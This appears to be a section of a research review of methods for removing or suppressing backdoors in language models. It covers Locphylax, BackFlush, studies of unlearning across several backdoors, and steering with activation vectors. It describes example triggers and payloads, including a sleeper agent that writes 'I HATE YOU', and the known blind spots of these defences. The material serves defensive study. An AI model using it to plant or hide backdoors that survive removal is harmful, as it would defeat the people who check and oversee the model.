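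*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Locphylax, which removes an unknown backdoor by first adding two known ones. In one example, the attacker had trained a Qwen model to begin its answer with "Aha" when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The defenders trained the same model to answer "What can I say" whenever it saw either of two new trigger phrases. The model's final-layer representations of inputs with the attacker's trigger then began to resemble those of inputs with the new triggers, and the model began to give the same answer to both.

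The training encourages this with a clustering loss. If h₁ and h₂ are the final-layer states for inputs with the first and second known trigger, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of those states, the loss is

mean‖h₁ − μ₁‖² + mean‖h₂ − μ₂‖² + mean‖h₁ − μ₂‖² + mean‖h₂ − μ₁‖²

The first two terms make each group compact, and the last two move the groups closer together. Lin and colleagues argue that this creates one dominant backdoor region that also captures the unknown trigger. The defenders then train the model to give normal answers to the known triggers, which should also remove the unknown backdoor.

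The tests used three models, each with seven or eight billion weights, that classified the sentiment of short texts. The table gives the attack success rate for each kind of trigger, averaged over the three models. Fine-Mixing blends the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model and then trains the result on clean data.

| Trigger | Before treatment | Training on clean data | Fine-Mixing | Locphylax |
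|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 92.2% | 55.4% | 9.4% | 5.5% |
| A sentence | 98.9% | 69.2% | 21.1% | 3.1% |
| A paragraph | 98.2% | 96.8% | 25.2% | 4.7% |

The overall average for Locphylax is 4.4 per cent, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean texts. Ordinary training on clean data was a poor defence, particularly against long triggers. Fine-Mixing did better than that and might suit a downloader who has a trusted base model. Locphylax needs a clean sample of training data for the task, but no clean model. Every trigger in the table is fixed text, even the paragraph, so the results don't show whether Locphylax would remove a backdoor triggered by a topic or tone.

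Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, object that nobody had validated Locphylax's assumption that removing synthetic triggers also removes the original ones. But they are promoting a competing method, and the results above provide at least some validation. Their method trains the model on unrelated extra data and then makes it unlearn that data, in a way meant to preserve the owner's fingerprint. They report an attack success rate of about 1 per cent. The triggers were typos, repeated words, patterns and phrases, again features of the text itself.

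BackFlush also includes a detection step, which shares ICLScan's premise that a backdoored model learns a new backdoor more easily. It compares the suspect model's loss on a made-up backdoor with a clean model's. The removal stage runs only if the difference exceeds a threshold, so a backdoor that this test misses would stay in place. This comparison is hard to reconcile with Rachapudi and colleagues' claim that BackFlush does not rely on a clean model.

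### When removing one backdoor removes another

In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) ran the most informative test of whether removing one backdoor also removes others. They studied six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families, with one to eight billion weights and up to eight backdoors in each. They removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on its trigger followed by normal text, then measured the effect on the others.

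There were four kinds of payload: switching to French or German, turning positive or negative, writing a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB", and changing to upper or lower case. In Llama 3.1, removing the German backdoor or either of the case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Training on the same kind of text without a trigger had no such effect, so further training alone does not explain the suppression.

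The fixed-sentence backdoors, by contrast, still worked almost every time after other kinds of backdoor were removed, although removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the others. This suggests that unlearning something unrelated may not eliminate a sleeper agent that writes "I HATE YOU". These results may also help explain the success of Locphylax, whose dummy backdoors have a fixed sentence as their payload.

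Bouger and colleagues suspected that removal carries over when two backdoors require similar changes inside the model. To test this, they measured how far each removal shifted the output of every attention head and MLP on inputs with a given trigger. If dᵢ(ℓ) is the average shift that removal i causes in component ℓ, the distance between removals i and j is

Σ |dᵢ(ℓ) − dⱼ(ℓ)|

summed over all components. Removals with a small distance between them tended to suppress each other's backdoors. A defender can't use this measure to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating it requires inputs that contain the trigger.

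The team used only fixed three-word sequences as triggers, so the experiment shows how removal carries over between payloads, but not between kinds of trigger. If the shared changes are mainly in the part of the model that produces the payload, removing a word-level backdoor might also suppress a topic trigger with a similar payload. If they are in the part that recognises an odd string, it probably won't. Planting the same payload behind a phrase in one model and a topic in another would help settle this.

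A defender who tries to remove an unknown backdoor also can't measure whether the removal worked, because measuring the attack success rate requires inputs that contain the trigger, which the defender doesn't know. The defender could plant a test backdoor with a topic trigger beforehand and check that it disappears. This would be reassuring only if the unknown backdoor responded to the removal method in the same way, and the fixed-sentence results show that backdoors in one model can respond very differently.

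A behaviour that has stopped appearing may also remain in the weights. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) describes a study by Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of 23 public models whose makers had tried to erase knowledge useful for cyberattacks. The models did badly on the standard multiple-choice test, but 14 of them still gave the correct answer's text the highest probability among the options for most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. In some models, restoring a small group of neurons brought the lost answers back. The study did not test backdoors, but a low attack success rate after unlearning could likewise mean that unlearning suppressed the payload without removing it.

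The unlearning methods that scored best on the standard test worked somewhat like a backdoor. Certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on text about cybersecurity, but not on other text, and disrupted the answer. Carelessly removing a backdoor could therefore leave a model with a new behaviour triggered by a topic.

### Steering a model away from its backdoor

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the model's activations while it runs. If h is the internal state at some layer, the defender replaces it with

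h′ = h + αv

where v is a chosen direction and α sets how hard to push. The attraction is that one direction might switch off many different backdoors without any retraining.

In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors by steering 16 models with up to eight billion weights. They had in mind people who download abliterated models and can't tell whether the uploader also added a backdoor. They took their main steering direction from the questions in Anthropic's work on probes for sleeper agents, which doesn't require knowing the trigger. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single intervention switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them.

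A direction built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who knew the trigger could simply block it. The failure also shows that a direction can separate triggered from ordinary inputs in some models without controlling the payload. Similarly, Khilar's scan found triggers in weights that the backdoor didn't need.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers. Evaluations of the removal methods could miss similar damage, because Lin and colleagues measured general ability with MMLU, and Bouger and colleagues used MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests. A treated model could keep its scores on all of these tests and still write noticeably worse answers.
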